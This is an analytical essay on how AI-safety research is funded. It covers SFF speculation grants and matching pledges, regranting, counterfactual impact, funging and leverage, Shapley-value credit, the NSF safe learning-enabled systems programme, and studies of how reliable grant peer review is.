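The Survival and Flourishing Fund offers speculation grants to people who cannot wait months for a decision. One person can approve these grants in as little as a week. The fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* (2025) describes about 40 "speculators" with a combined budget of about $20 million, up from $4 million at the start. A speculator typically has $400,000 to award.

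The next S-process round evaluates the same project, and the fund subtracts the speculation grant from the amount the round recommends. If the round recommends less than the project has already received, the project keeps the difference. For example, the Center for AI Safety received $433,911 in advance, while the 2025 round recommended $289,000. Across all the organisations on the 2025 list, these differences totalled $0.59 million. That total excludes any applicant who received a speculation grant but no recommendation, so it understates the disagreement between recommenders and speculators.

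The round also determines how much the speculator can spend next:

new budget = old budget − grant + v × (S/V)

Here v is the value of the speculator's grant according to the recommenders' curves, V is the total value of all the speculation grants under review, and S is the sum that Tallinn sets aside to refill budgets. The fund measures v in units of the value of the round's best dollar.

Suppose one speculator gave $50,000 to project A, another gave $50,000 to project B, and the round uses only the first recommender's original curves. The value of A's next dollar falls from 1.0 to 0.83 over the first $50,000, so the grant to A is worth $45,833. The grant to B is worth $27,500. If Tallinn sets aside $100,000 and it is split in proportion to those values, A's supporter gets $62,500 back and B's gets $37,500. If each speculator started with $400,000, after making their grants and receiving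 these amounts they have $412,500 and $387,500.

Unlike most funders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund automatically gives more money to speculators if the next group of recommenders likes the projects they chose. The recommenders usually judge a project within a year, often before it has produced anything, so a speculator can gain by predicting their opinions even if those opinions are wrong. Five of the nine recommenders who made their names public in 2025 are also on the fund's list of speculators. The fund ignores a recommender's own curves when it evaluates her speculation grants, which prevents her from rewarding herself, but she may still know her colleagues' tastes unusually well.

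Speculation grants have also become the main way into the S-process. An applicant now needs one to be sure of an evaluation, although a recommender can occasionally add an application without one. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reports that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant. That figure covers only evaluated applications, so it does not show how many applicants failed to find a speculator. An unusual project therefore usually needs an enthusiastic speculator to get it into the round and an enthusiastic recommender to fund it.

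### Regrantors who decide alone

Regranting gives one person similar freedom without a later panel vote. The FTX Future Fund, which depended on FTX's founder for its money, gave budgets to many regrantors in 2022. Its staff screened the regrantors' proposals, mainly for serious risks, but did not try to redo their evaluations. The programme ended when FTX collapsed that November, before anyone could learn much from its results.

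Manifund runs a smaller version of this process. Its regrantors publish their reasons, and its staff check that each grant is legal and unlikely to do harm. Its grants averaged about $26,000 in 2025, which is too small to justify a panel of twelve. A regrantor who knows the researcher's work can decide in an afternoon.

A regrantor has no reason to understate a project's value in the hope that a fellow panel member will fund it, though she may still hope that another funder will. She also doesn't need to guess what a panel will think. But nobody else has to check her decision before the money is spent, and applicants can try one regrantor after another. If each of 40 regrantors independently has a 5% chance of mistakenly funding a harmful project, the chance that at least one would fund it is 87%. Publishing the reasons for a grant helps if other people read them in time to catch a mistake.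 Regrantors also tend to fund people they have heard of, so they may repeat the pattern that Rebecca Kagan criticised at the Long-Term Future Fund.

A single good judge is probably enough for small grants to individuals, which can rarely do much harm. The case for a panel is stronger when a grant would fund a large organisation or a public campaign.

### Rounds and rules in 2025 and 2026

Recommendations in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round totalled $34.33 million, far more than the fund's estimate of $10–20 million. For 2026, the fund plans to distribute $14–28 million through its main round, with $10–20 million for the Main Track and $2–4 million each for the Freedom and Fairness Tracks. Another $6–12 million is for three new rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each with its own recommenders. The most the fund plans to distribute through the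 main round is less than the 2025 total, so alignment researchers may have less to compete for unless the fund exceeds its estimate again.

Applications for the 2026 main round closed on 22 April. The fund expected to announce recommendations in September and pay the grants by the end of the year. It expected results from the three themed rounds by the end of November.

In 2025 the fund also introduced matching pledges, which pay out only if an organisation raises money from other donors. They made up $9.7 million, or 28%, of that year's recommendations. Each organisation chooses how much Tallinn adds to every outside dollar, from 25 cents to $4. FAR AI chose 25 cents, so it must raise about $2.9 million elsewhere to collect its full $719,000 pledge.

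The software gave a higher value to applicants who accepted such pledges, because it counted the effect of the outside money they would have to raise. This justifies favouring them only to the extent that the other donors would not have given the money anyway.

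## When several funders could pay: counterfactual impact, funging and leverage

Suppose a funder is considering an alignment project that would do 10 units of good. There is a 60% chance that another foundation would pay for it otherwise, and that foundation's next-best project is worth 7 units. If the funder pays, there is a 40% chance that it has made the project happen, which adds 10 units. There is a 60% chance that the project would have gone ahead anyway, in which case the grant only frees the foundation's money for its next-best project, which adds 7. The grant's expected counterfactual impact is:

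0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 7 = 8.2

The funder should compare this with the best other use of its own money. If it could spend the same sum on a project worth 9 that nobody else would support, it should choose that project, even though 9 is less than 10. If its best alternative is worth 8, it should pay for the first project.

Grantmakers call this displacement funging. It costs only 1.8 units here because the foundation has something good to do with the money. If its next-best project were worth 1 unit, the grant's impact would fall to 4.6. For a project worth V, a chance p that someone else would pay, and a next-best use worth W:

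counterfactual impact = (1 − p)V + pW

The funder has to judge W by its own values, not the other foundation's, so W depends heavily on who the other foundation is. A specialist in AI safety would probably move the money to another alignment project that had just missed its bar. A general science agency would probably move it to research with no bearing on AI risk. If W is 7, funging can remove at most 3 of the 10 units, even if the other foundation was certain to pay, but it can remove nearly all of them if W is close to zero.

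GiveWell's *The fungibility question* (2024) applies this reasoning to a programme that gives children preventive malaria drugs. GiveWell estimated a 20% chance that one of the two largest malaria funders would replace GiveWell's money in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and a 65% chance in Togo. It valued a dollar of other spending by the Global Fund, one of those two funders, at about 14% as much as a dollar spent on the programme. Assuming no government would have replaced the money either, a dollar from GiveWell keeps 83% of its apparent value in Sokoto and 44% in Togo. This explains much of the difference between GiveWell's final estimates, which put the programme in Sokoto at about 30 times the value of giving people cash and the one in Togo at about 11 times.

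A reader asked where the 20% and 65% came from, and a GiveWell employee replied that they were "necessarily subjective guesses". GiveWell has occasionally checked how often programmes it turned down found money elsewhere. An alignment funder could do the same with applicants it rejected, but the resulting rate would probably underestimate how often the projects it likes best could find other funding, since other funders are most likely to want those.

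### Money that brings in other money

A grant can also cause another funder to pay for something it would not otherwise have funded, an effect called leverage. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) explains this with an invented charity that buys $5,000 of magic pills. The government then spends $5,000 distributing them, and they save 1,000 lives. Without the charity, the government would have spent that $5,000 on something that saved 250 lives.

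GiveWell had used three methods over the years to calculate the cost of saving a life:

- Until about 2013 it counted everybody's costs equally, which gives $10,000 / 1,000 = $10.
- From 2014 to 2016 it discounted the government's costs by half, because the money would otherwise have done half as much good per dollar. That gives $7,500 / 1,000 = $7.50.
- Since 2017 it has counted only the charity's costs and subtracted the lives the government would have saved anyway, which gives $5,000 / 750 = $6.67.

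The last method follows directly from the idea of counterfactual impact, but it relies on knowing that the charity caused the government to pay. Each funder may believe that it brought in the other. For example, if a foundation pays an alignment team's salaries and a company donates the computing time, each can say that its contribution attracted the other's.

GiveWell's *Leverage in charity* (2011) gives the extreme example of a charity that asks 50 million people for $1 each, on condition that all the others give too. Every donor could claim to have raised $50 million. GiveWell concluded that donors should be suspicious of very high claimed leverage. If another funder is already paying 90% of the costs, it would probably have covered the last 10% too, so the new donor is just saving it money. A funder that contributes much less than the donor is more likely to be contributing because of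 the donor.

### The 2023 match for the Long-Term Future Fund

In August 2023 Open Philanthropy stopped giving fixed grants to the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund and offered to match other people's donations instead. Parikh's *EA Funds organisational update* (2023) sets out the terms. For six months, Open Philanthropy would give $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million per fund. It would not match donations from anyone who gave the two funds a combined total of more than $5 million a year, or who seemed to give more than $20 million a year to the wider field.

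Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy wrote that the match was meant to make the funds less dependent on Open Philanthropy's opinion of them. It would give more influence to outsiders who had evaluated the funds and liked them, and might protect Open Philanthropy against its own blind spots. She excluded the largest donors because matching them could have made the funds more dependent on a few big funders. Open Philanthropy supplied 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022, according to Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh's fundraising appeal (2023).

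Zhang and Parikh argued that the match also made donations less fungible. Under the fixed grants, an extra dollar from the public could have led Open Philanthropy to give a dollar less, whereas under the match Open Philanthropy would give two dollars more.

In Jeff Kaufman's *The Counterfactual Validity of Donation Matching*, a donor has to trust that the matcher will pay if she gives and would not have paid if she hadn't. The 2023 match partly met this test. Zabel said that Open Philanthropy would otherwise probably spend the money on other longtermist grants, which aim to benefit the long-term future. A donor could therefore move money to the Long-Term Future Fund, but only from work with similar aims.

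How much that is worth depends on her opinion of Open Philanthropy. If she thinks a dollar of its other grants does r times as much good as a dollar to the fund, her matched dollar does as much good as 1 + 2(1 − r) unmatched dollars. That is $2.80 if r is 0.1, but only $1.20 if r is 0.9, far less than the $3 implied by a "2:1 match". If she thinks Open Philanthropy's other grants are even slightly better than the fund's, the match makes her donation less valuable than it would be unmatched.

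The cap reduced the leverage further. Donors had used up the Long-Term Future Fund's match by 21 December, almost six weeks before the deadline. Someone who gave $100 in September only claimed $200 of Open Philanthropy's money that a later donor would have claimed, if the match would have run out without her gift. The Infrastructure Fund had earned only $1.3 million of its $3.5 million match by 21 December, and Zhang expected it to fall short, so gifts to that fund probably did bring in extra money.

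Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, lists two grants made to EA Funds that December, totalling $5.03 million, for operating costs and regranting through the two funds. Donations had earned $4.8 million in matching money by 21 December. If these grants were the match, Open Philanthropy did not pay the full $7 million regardless of what donors gave.

Open Philanthropy may also have gained some leverage by encouraging the public to give more. Parikh had estimated from past trends that the Long-Term Future Fund would receive about $720,000 in six months, and donors gave at least $1.75 million in less than five months. The match cannot explain the whole difference, because the fund was also appealing urgently for money at the time and many people give in December.

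Organisations can more easily claim Tallinn's matching pledges through the Survival and Flourishing Fund without raising any new money. The fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* allows an organisation to count donations promised before the pledge, as long as the money arrives afterwards, and gifts from people who never heard of the pledge.

Suppose a recommender values an organisation's next dollar at 1.0, and the value of each further dollar falls steadily to zero at $300,000. She therefore values the first $100,000 at 83,333 and the first $200,000 at 133,333. The organisation asks for $100,000 as a one-to-one matching pledge, and its regular donors have already promised $100,000. If the software counts the pledge as fully claimed, it multiplies her curve by 1.6, the ratio of those two values, even though the pledge has attracted no new money. An applicant can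 ask the fund not to match its regular donors, but then it has to find the matching money elsewhere.

### When everyone claims the whole result

When several funders support the same project, their counterfactual impacts can add up to more than the good it does. Suppose Alice and Bob each give $1,000 to a project that costs $2,000 and does 15 units of good. The project would have failed if either had not given, so each can claim all 15 units, and together they claim 30. In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) adds that each could have funded a separate project worth 10 units. Together, the separate projects would do 20 units of good, but each donor can claim more by funding the joint one.

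Claims of counterfactual impact can also add up to less than the total impact. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently. If either one hadn't, the world would still have had it from the other, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero.

Sempere's remedy is the Shapley value, a way of dividing credit that comes from game theory. Imagine that the participants arrive one at a time, and note how much each adds on arrival. A participant's Shapley value is the average of what they add over every possible order of arrival:

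φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of participants, and the sum runs over every group S that does not include participant i. The size of S is |S|, and v(S) is the good that S would do alone. The factor in the first pair of brackets is the share of arrival orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Alice adds nothing if she arrives before Bob, because her $1,000 alone is not enough, and 15 if she arrives after him. Her Shapley value is the average of the two, 7.5. The table shows this case and three others from Sempere, with the value of the calculus example set at 10. Values in the last two rows are in millions of dollars' worth of bednets.

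| Case | Total good | Counterfactual impact of each | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both donors are necessary | 15 | 15 and 15 | 7.5 and 7.5 |
| Either person would have been enough | 10 | 0 and 0 | 5 and 5 |
| Leverage: a charity's $1 million attracts $0.4 million from a foundation that would have spent it half as well | 1.4 | 1.2 and 0.4 | 1.1 and 0.3 |
| Funging: a charity's $1 million displaces $0.5 million from a government, which spends it half as well | 1.25 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.875 and 0.375 |

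Shapley values always add up to the total good. Participants who contribute in the same way get the same credit, and someone who never adds anything gets none. These properties are useful for comparing track records. If a research group needed both of two foundations to succeed, a donor who reads both annual reports should not count the success twice.

Sempere went further and recommended that funders choose projects by Shapley value. This can lead them to choose the less valuable project. Suppose Bob has already paid his $1,000 to the joint project. Alice can complete it, which adds 15 units, or pay for a separate project worth 10. If she counts only her 7.5-unit share of the joint project, she will choose the separate one, and Bob's money will be wasted.

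One reply is that Alice should treat Bob's payment as fixed, since he can no longer change it. She then gets credit for all 15 units and makes the right choice. But once Bob's decision is fixed, her Shapley value equals her counterfactual impact.

Something similar happens if another funder is certain to support a project worth 30 and has no other good use for its money. Either funder could pay alone, so each has a Shapley value of 15. Judged by Shapley value, this project looks better than one worth 10 that nobody else would support, even though paying for the first project achieves nothing.

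Counterfactual reasoning also doesn't force Alice and Bob into the joint project. If Alice expects Bob to fund his separate project, her best choice is to fund a separate one too, because the joint project would fail without him. They end up with the worse result only if each expects the other to choose the joint project, and they could prevent that by talking to each other. Two funders who want to do the most good together can look for the plan with the highest total impact, without dividing the credit.

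The division also depends on how one counts the participants. In another of Sempere's examples, a charity sends reminders that lead 500,000 more people to use a government's vaccination service. The charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one participant, but only about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary. Dividing the credit for an alignment grant requires the same kind of arbitrary choice about whether the donor, the foundation and the grantmaker are one participant or three.

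### Waiting for someone else to pay

Other funders' decisions are rarely as fixed as Bob's payment. If two funders both want a project to happen, each would prefer the other to pay, so each has a reason to hide its plans and wait. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014) recommends that they tell each other the truth and split the cost. A commenter preferred that one funder pay for the whole project while both looked for the next-best use of the other's money, which works if they have similar values.

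That year, a donor privately told GiveWell of a plan to give $1 million to a deworming charity. GiveWell thought the charity should receive $6.3 million in total, while the donor wanted it to receive up to $8.3 million. If GiveWell had taken the gift into account, it would have recommended $1 million less from others, and the gift would not have changed the charity's income. If the donor had kept quiet until the end of the year, the charity would have received $7.3 million. They agreed on a target of $6.8 million, so by being honest the donor lost half of the gift's effect rather than all of it.

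GiveWell also persuaded Good Ventures to announce its grants before most individual donors gave. If the largest funder gives last and tops up every charity to a target amount, smaller donors cannot affect how much any charity receives.

An organisation with savings can withstand a funder's delay more easily than a researcher whose salary depends on the decision. In a question session he hosted in September 2023, Linch Zhang said that the Long-Term Future Fund was holding some applications until it had more money and trying to refer others elsewhere, and that both caused delays.

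Grantees can also lose by finding a second funder. Suppose a research group needs $1 million and its main funder always pays whatever is missing. If the group raises $200,000 elsewhere, the main funder gives $200,000 less. The group gains nothing, and the new donor has in effect paid for the main funder's next-best project. The group therefore has little reason to look for other donors or to mention any it finds. One commenter on Parikh's announcement of the match believed that people with Open Philanthropy grants were ineligible for the Long-Term Future Fund by default, and asked whether that would change.

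The main funder can avoid this by announcing in advance a fixed sum or a fixed share of a budget, as Open Philanthropy did when it aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. But it then risks giving more than the group can use well. A matching pledge goes further, because the main funder gives more when others do.

### Projects that nobody else will fund

A funder that only wants to maximise its counterfactual impact should look for projects that others ignore. But others may have ignored them for good reasons, which is the adverse selection Zhang warned new donors about.

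Suppose a project is worth 10 if it is sound and nothing if it has a hidden flaw, and that 80% of such projects are sound. A well-informed foundation funds 60% of the sound ones and 10% of the flawed ones. A project it refuses has a 64% chance of being sound, so its expected value is 6.4. A project it would accept has an expected value of 9.6, but a second funder that pays for it first only frees the foundation's money for its next-best use. If that use is worth 7, the second funder does slightly better by funding the project the foundation would have accepted than the one it refused.

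If the foundation never looked at the project, however, the project is still worth 8 and nobody is about to pay for it. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker estimated in Zhang's question session that only about 10% of the Long-Term Future Fund's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy. She would not infer much from Open Philanthropy's not having funded a particular project, because its grantmakers were so short of time. A grantmaker therefore has reason to ask whether anyone else has examined a neglected project before funding it.

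Some funders only support work that would not happen without their money. AISI's Challenge Fund, which is separate from the Alignment Project, offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project, and in *Grants* AISI asks for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". This keeps public money from going to work that a company or charity would have supported anyway. But if AISI applied this condition strictly, it would reject the project at the start of this section, which has a 60% chance of other support and an impact of 8.2, in favour of one with an impact of 8 that nobody else would fund. The condition also gives applicants a reason not to mention other possible funders, and AISI would have difficulty finding out about them.

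### Why good organisations still have funding gaps

In May 2026 Coefficient Giving advertised for more grantmakers, saying that without them millions of dollars would go unspent for another year. This puzzled a commenter who had been a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). He named five organisations, including METR and MATS, that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million. SFF recommenders moved millions of dollars to groups like these after a month or two of part-time work. He argued that either this worked, and Coefficient Giving could do the same, or it was too hard to do well in that time, and SFF was doing harm and should stop.

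A team leader at Coefficient Giving gave four reasons why an organisation it rates well might still need money:

- The organisation wants a wider range of funders, and money from other sources is scarcer than money from Coefficient Giving.
- It could do some good with more money, but not enough to reach Coefficient Giving's funding bar.
- It has only recently become able to use more, and Coefficient Giving cannot reinvestigate every grantee every few months.
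- It is waiting for Coefficient Giving to consider a renewal or a larger grant, and nobody will have time soon.

He added that the commenter's information might sometimes be out of date because the organisation had just won a large grant. Someone else pointed out that Coefficient Giving had already funded almost all of the five, most of them within the past year.

These reasons have different implications for another donor. An organisation that wants to be more independent of Coefficient Giving needs money from other funders, so a gift is unlikely to displace Coefficient Giving's funding. A gift to an organisation below Coefficient Giving's bar also displaces none of that funding, but the donor needs either a reason to think the work is better than Coefficient Giving believes or a lower bar of her own.

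In the last two cases, Coefficient Giving will probably pay later. Suppose it would give an organisation $1 million in six months, but a donor gives that sum today, so the organisation can start six months earlier. If Coefficient Giving then sees no gap and keeps its money, the effect of the gift is the earlier start plus whatever Coefficient Giving does with the $1 million. When Coefficient Giving is short of staff, it may not use the money for another year, so W is lower than the quality of its next-best project suggests. The early gift is still worthwhile if six months matter a great deal, as they might to a group that would otherwise lose researchers.

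The four reasons answer much of the commenter's puzzle. The Survival and Flourishing Fund can do good by giving organisations money sooner, or from a different source, even if its recommenders are no better at judging projects. But his criticism still has some force when organisations are only waiting for staff time, because Coefficient Giving already knows these grantees well and a quick interim grant would need much less work than a full investigation. The team leader replied that most of the new staff's time would go to strategy and to recruiting founders for projects that did not yet exist, which takes longer than choosing among applications.

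He also said that private information made him doubt some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grantees, though he was unfamiliar with many of them. Another commenter suggested that Coefficient Giving tell the fund which of the four reasons applied to each applicant. This would take little time for grantees that Coefficient Giving's staff had recently examined, and recommenders could see whether their money would add to Coefficient Giving's or replace it.

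## The US National Science Foundation's safety programme and the evidence on peer review

In 2023 Open Philanthropy helped pay for a programme of AI safety grants but had no say in who received them. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds university research, ran the programme and relied on peer review, in which outside researchers in the same field assess each proposal. The other alignment funders described so far mostly rely on a few grantmakers or advisors of their own. Few people have tested how well those grantmakers choose, but researchers have studied peer review for decades, often using medical grants.

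### What NSF asked for

In its 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, the NSF planned to spend $20 million over two years on about 18 grants. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four.

A learning-enabled system, such as a self-driving car, has a part that learns from data. NSF counted such a system as safe if, for example, it kept working in unfamiliar conditions, withstood rare extreme events and tolerated human error. Its examples of unwanted behaviour included "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to what alignment researchers worry about. NSF excluded research on defending systems against attackers, and research that would improve safety only by making a system more accurate at ordinary tasks.

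NSF judges every proposal on its intellectual merit, meaning its potential to advance knowledge, and on its broader impacts, meaning its potential to benefit society. For this programme it added four criteria:

- Components: which parts of the system learn from data, and why they are appropriate for it.
- Rationale: what safety means for the system as a whole, in plain language, and why it matters there.
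- Safety plan: the conditions under which the system should be safe, and a technique for finding out how safe it is.
- Validation: how the researchers will test that technique, using simulations, prototypes and real systems.

Each criterion had its own section in the proposal, and NSF returned without review any proposal that lacked any of the four sections. Applicants for the larger projects also had to plan experiments on a real system.

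Deception probes like the invented pair's could have qualified, because NSF wanted new methods for inspecting the internal logic of learned models. The pair would have had to state the conditions under which their probes work, which would have exposed the weakness the grantmaker found in their training examples. But they could not have applied on their own, since NSF accepted proposals only from US universities and non-profit research organisations. A purely conceptual project could not have met the validation criterion.

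An NSF programme officer reads each proposal and usually gets reviews from three to ten outside experts. The officer considers their advice and recommends a decision to a division director. NSF aims to tell applicants its decision within six months. It sends them the full text of the reviews without the reviewers' names, whereas the Long-Term Future Fund rarely gave detailed reasons.

Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe the process and read the unsigned reviews, but NSF made the decisions. NSF also barred their employees from taking any part in a proposal, even by writing a letter of support. Giving up control over the choice of projects may have let Open Philanthropy fund academics who would never have applied to a private foundation. Open Philanthropy could also have scored the same proposals privately to compare its judgement with that of the academic reviewers.

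NSF made 11 awards in the first round, worth $10.9 million. Most concern robots, vehicles, power systems or reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. A team at the University of Virginia, for example, planned to create rare but realistic traffic scenarios that make self-driving software fail. Only two award summaries, one from Harvard and one from UCLA and the University of Illinois, clearly concern generative AI.

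NSF's criteria suited engineers who already write precise safety requirements for vehicles and power systems. A precise requirement for a chatbot's honesty is much harder to write. The list of awards does not show whether the reviewers preferred engineering projects or whether few researchers from other fields applied.

The call's second and last deadline was in January 2024, and NSF has since archived the programme. Any four-year projects from that round could run into 2028.

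### Would other reviewers choose the same proposals?

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. They had 43 reviewers assess a set of 25 real applications and found that reviewers of the same application did not agree on its quality in either their scores or their written comments.

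According to an account by the University of Wisconsin–Madison, where the team worked, each reviewer gave worse scores to proposals in which they listed more weaknesses. But reviewers differed in how much each weakness lowered the score, so two reviewers could find the same number of weaknesses in a proposal and score it differently.

Discussion persuaded reviewers to agree with others on their own panel, but not with other panels. In *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, Carnes and Pier (2017) measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. Afterwards, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, slightly worse than chance. A unanimous panel is therefore not strong evidence that a proposal is good, unless its members already agreed before they met.

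The experiment probably makes peer review look worse than it is, because NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications. Reviewers have little to agree about when every proposal is good. Statisticians define the reliability of a single review as

r = B / (B + E)

where B is the variance caused by differences between proposals and E is the variance caused by everything else, such as the reviewer's taste or mood. If B is 1 and E is 2, reliability is 0.33. If the funder then looks only at its best proposals, and B among them is 0.2, reliability falls to 0.09 even though the reviewers are just as careful as before.

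In *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity of grant peer review*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee analysed 72 real applications to a biomedical programme, each scored by three reviewers. Across all 72, the reliability of a single review was 0.37 or 0.43, depending on the statistical method. When they analysed only the best-rated proposals, reliability was much lower, and in several cases zero.

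Reviewers can separate good proposals from bad ones, but a funder that can afford only one in ten also has to choose among the good ones. Erosheva and colleagues point out that the reviewers had to rate proposals across the whole range of quality, and might do better if asked to compare only the best. A funder could test this by scoring its shortlist in a second round.

A much larger study now gives a clearer estimate. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. A funder can improve on this by averaging several independent reviews. With k reviewers, the reliability of their average is

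R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The table applies this formula to r = 0.23, the figure for the Norwegian Research Council, the largest of the four. The last column assumes that a funder supports one proposal in five and that scores follow a bell curve.

| Reviewers | Reliability of their average | Share of their choices that a second, similar group would also choose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 30% |
| 3 | 0.47 | 42% |
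| 10 | 0.75 | 60% |

Choosing at random would give 20%, so one reader is only a little better than chance at picking the proposals another reader would pick. Many applicants to the Long-Term Future Fund had only one reader apart from its chair. Researchers often treat a reliability of 0.75 as good. The four Norwegian funders would have needed between 8 and 14 reviewers per application to reach it, but on average they had between 3 and 5.

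Hesselberg and colleagues also examined why reviewers disagreed. Stable differences between reviewers, such as some being stricter than others, accounted for only 3% of the variation in disagreement, and correcting every score for strictness would have reduced disagreement by about 1.5%. The rest of the variation depended mostly on the application and on how each reviewer read it. Training reviewers to use the scale the same way is therefore unlikely to help much.

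Reviewers disagreed most in the humanities and least in mathematics and the natural sciences. The gap was only about 13% of average disagreement, and it may reflect how one Norwegian funder runs its humanities panels. It is therefore weak evidence that reviewers would disagree more about conceptual alignment research than about theoretical alignment research, although they might, since they can check the steps of a proof but not the steps of a forecast about future AI.

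Some funders report much better agreement. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of a European Union research programme, found that reviewers' independent scores were very close, perhaps partly because most of the proposals were good. But close scores are not always useful to a funder. At the Foundation Dam, one of the four Norwegian funders, reviewers disagreed least in absolute terms but had the lowest reliability, because they gave most applications similar scores.

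### Do better scores predict better research?

Even reviewers who agree may all be wrong. The best way to test their scores would be to fund proposals at random and compare the scores with the results. Instead, researchers have usually compared the scores of funded grants with the papers and citations that followed.

The largest of these comparisons covered more than 130,000 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. NIH gives applications a percentile score, where 0 is best. Among applicants with similar records, a score about ten points worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer papers. This suggests the reviewers learned something from the proposals that the applicants' CVs did not show.

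Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed these data and reached a gloomier conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Within this group, scores explained about 1% of the differences in productivity. Given a more productive grant and a less productive one picked at random, the scores would rank them correctly about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the grants with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations.

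The two results are compatible. Scores are somewhat informative over the whole range of applications but much less so among the best, and reliability follows the same pattern. But Fang and colleagues go too far when they conclude that ranking good applications has "minimal impact". They estimate that each additional percentile point was associated with 9.6 fewer citations, so two grants ten points apart differed by 96 citations on average, which is large given that the median was 128. They note that changes in how often scientists cite one another may explain part of this difference. Citations vary so much between individual grants that a small funder would never notice the difference, but a funder making thousands of awards could gain a good deal from it.

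Neither analysis included rejected applications, so neither shows how many excellent projects NIH missed.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to alignment. An NIH applicant usually runs a laboratory and has preliminary data, whereas many alignment applicants have neither. More importantly, a panel that predicted citations well might only have been predicting what other researchers would find fashionable. The evidence on agreement between reviewers probably applies better, because the Norwegian data cover many fields and show low reliability at all four funders.

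### Experts judging work close to their own

The best-informed reviewer of a proposal often works on the same problem and may also want that problem to get more money. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, tried to separate the effects of reviewers' expertise and bias at NIH. She treated a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work.

To detect bias, she also needed to know the quality of applications that NIH had refused. She judged it by the papers that came from each application's preliminary work, which scientists often publish even if they get no grant. If two applications lead to equally good papers but the one whose reviewers work in more closely related areas is more likely to be funded, those reviewers are probably favouring their own area. If those reviewers are also better at telling strong applications from weak ones, they are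 better informed.

Li found that each additional permanent panel member who worked in a related area raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3%, according to Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased*. But reviewers in closely related areas were also better at recognising work that would earn many citations, and this slightly outweighed their bias. Excluding them would have lowered the average quality of funded projects by about 3%, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017).

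Having a reviewer who works on the same topic can also hurt an applicant. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* (2016) cites a blinded experiment in which reviewers were harsher on proposals close to their own work. Specialists see flaws that others miss, and reviewers who don't know whose proposal they are reading cannot favour a friend. At NIH, by contrast, reviewers knew who the applicants were. Hiding applicants' names might therefore remove some favouritism, but it could also disadvantage proposals that happened to reach a specialist.

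Li's estimate may not hold for alignment, where reviewers' expertise and bias could both have larger effects. If NIH excludes the people closest to a proposal, it can still find biologists who understand most of it. An alignment funder that does the same may be left with machine learning academics who can assess the experiments but have never thought about whether the work would reduce risk. Alignment reviewers may also have closer ties to an applicant than having cited her paper. They may have employed her, shared an office with her or competed with her for the same grant.

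Suppose 30 people can judge a proposal on deception probes. The funder excludes 8 who have written papers with the applicants, 7 others who have worked at the same organisation, and 9 more who have their own proposals in the round. That leaves 6 people, or 3 if half of them are too busy. The pool may be even smaller for very specialised work, as Open Philanthropy found when it looked for people to judge MIRI's research.

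Reviewers in a small field may also make the same mistakes. The formula for averaging reviews assumes that reviewers err independently. If their errors have a correlation of c, the average of k reviews has this much error variance, compared with a single review:

c + (1 − c)/k

If reviewers' errors are independent, averaging ten reviewers' scores reduces the error variance to 10% of a single reviewer's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, it falls only to 37%, and adding more reviewers can never bring it below 30%. If everyone qualified to review a proposal learned the subject from the same few people, they may all overrate the same kind of project, and the funder could easily mistake their agreement for good judgement.

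### Conflict rules, outsiders and paid time

NSF asks applicants to list everyone involved in a project so it can avoid reviewers with a conflict of interest. Applicants can also name people they would prefer not to review their proposal. These rules work well when there are plenty of other reviewers. In a small field, a funder can instead take information from people with a conflict but keep them out of the decision, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund does. This keeps most of the expertise that Li found valuable, but some bias remains because these people can still choose which facts to mention.

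A funder could also bring in outside generalists. They are unlikely to have worked with the applicants, and the evidence gives no reason to think they would agree less than specialists do. In Norway, hand-picked experts disagreed about 15% more than other reviewers. Hesselberg and colleagues had expected the opposite, and suggest that experts notice more points on which informed people can reasonably differ. But outsiders may agree because none of them has noticed a problem. They are most useful for questions that do not depend on views about AI risk, such as whether an experiment has a proper control or whether a proof is correct. Funders still need insiders to judge whether the result would matter.

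Paying reviewers would help if they then spent more time on each proposal. The Norwegian study did not test payment, but reviewers responsible for a more thorough assessment disagreed about 6% less than ordinary panel members. The effect is small, but Hesselberg and colleagues consider time and effort a more dependable way to reduce disagreement than expertise. They also cite a review of ten controlled trials of reviewer training, which found no clear evidence that any method worked.

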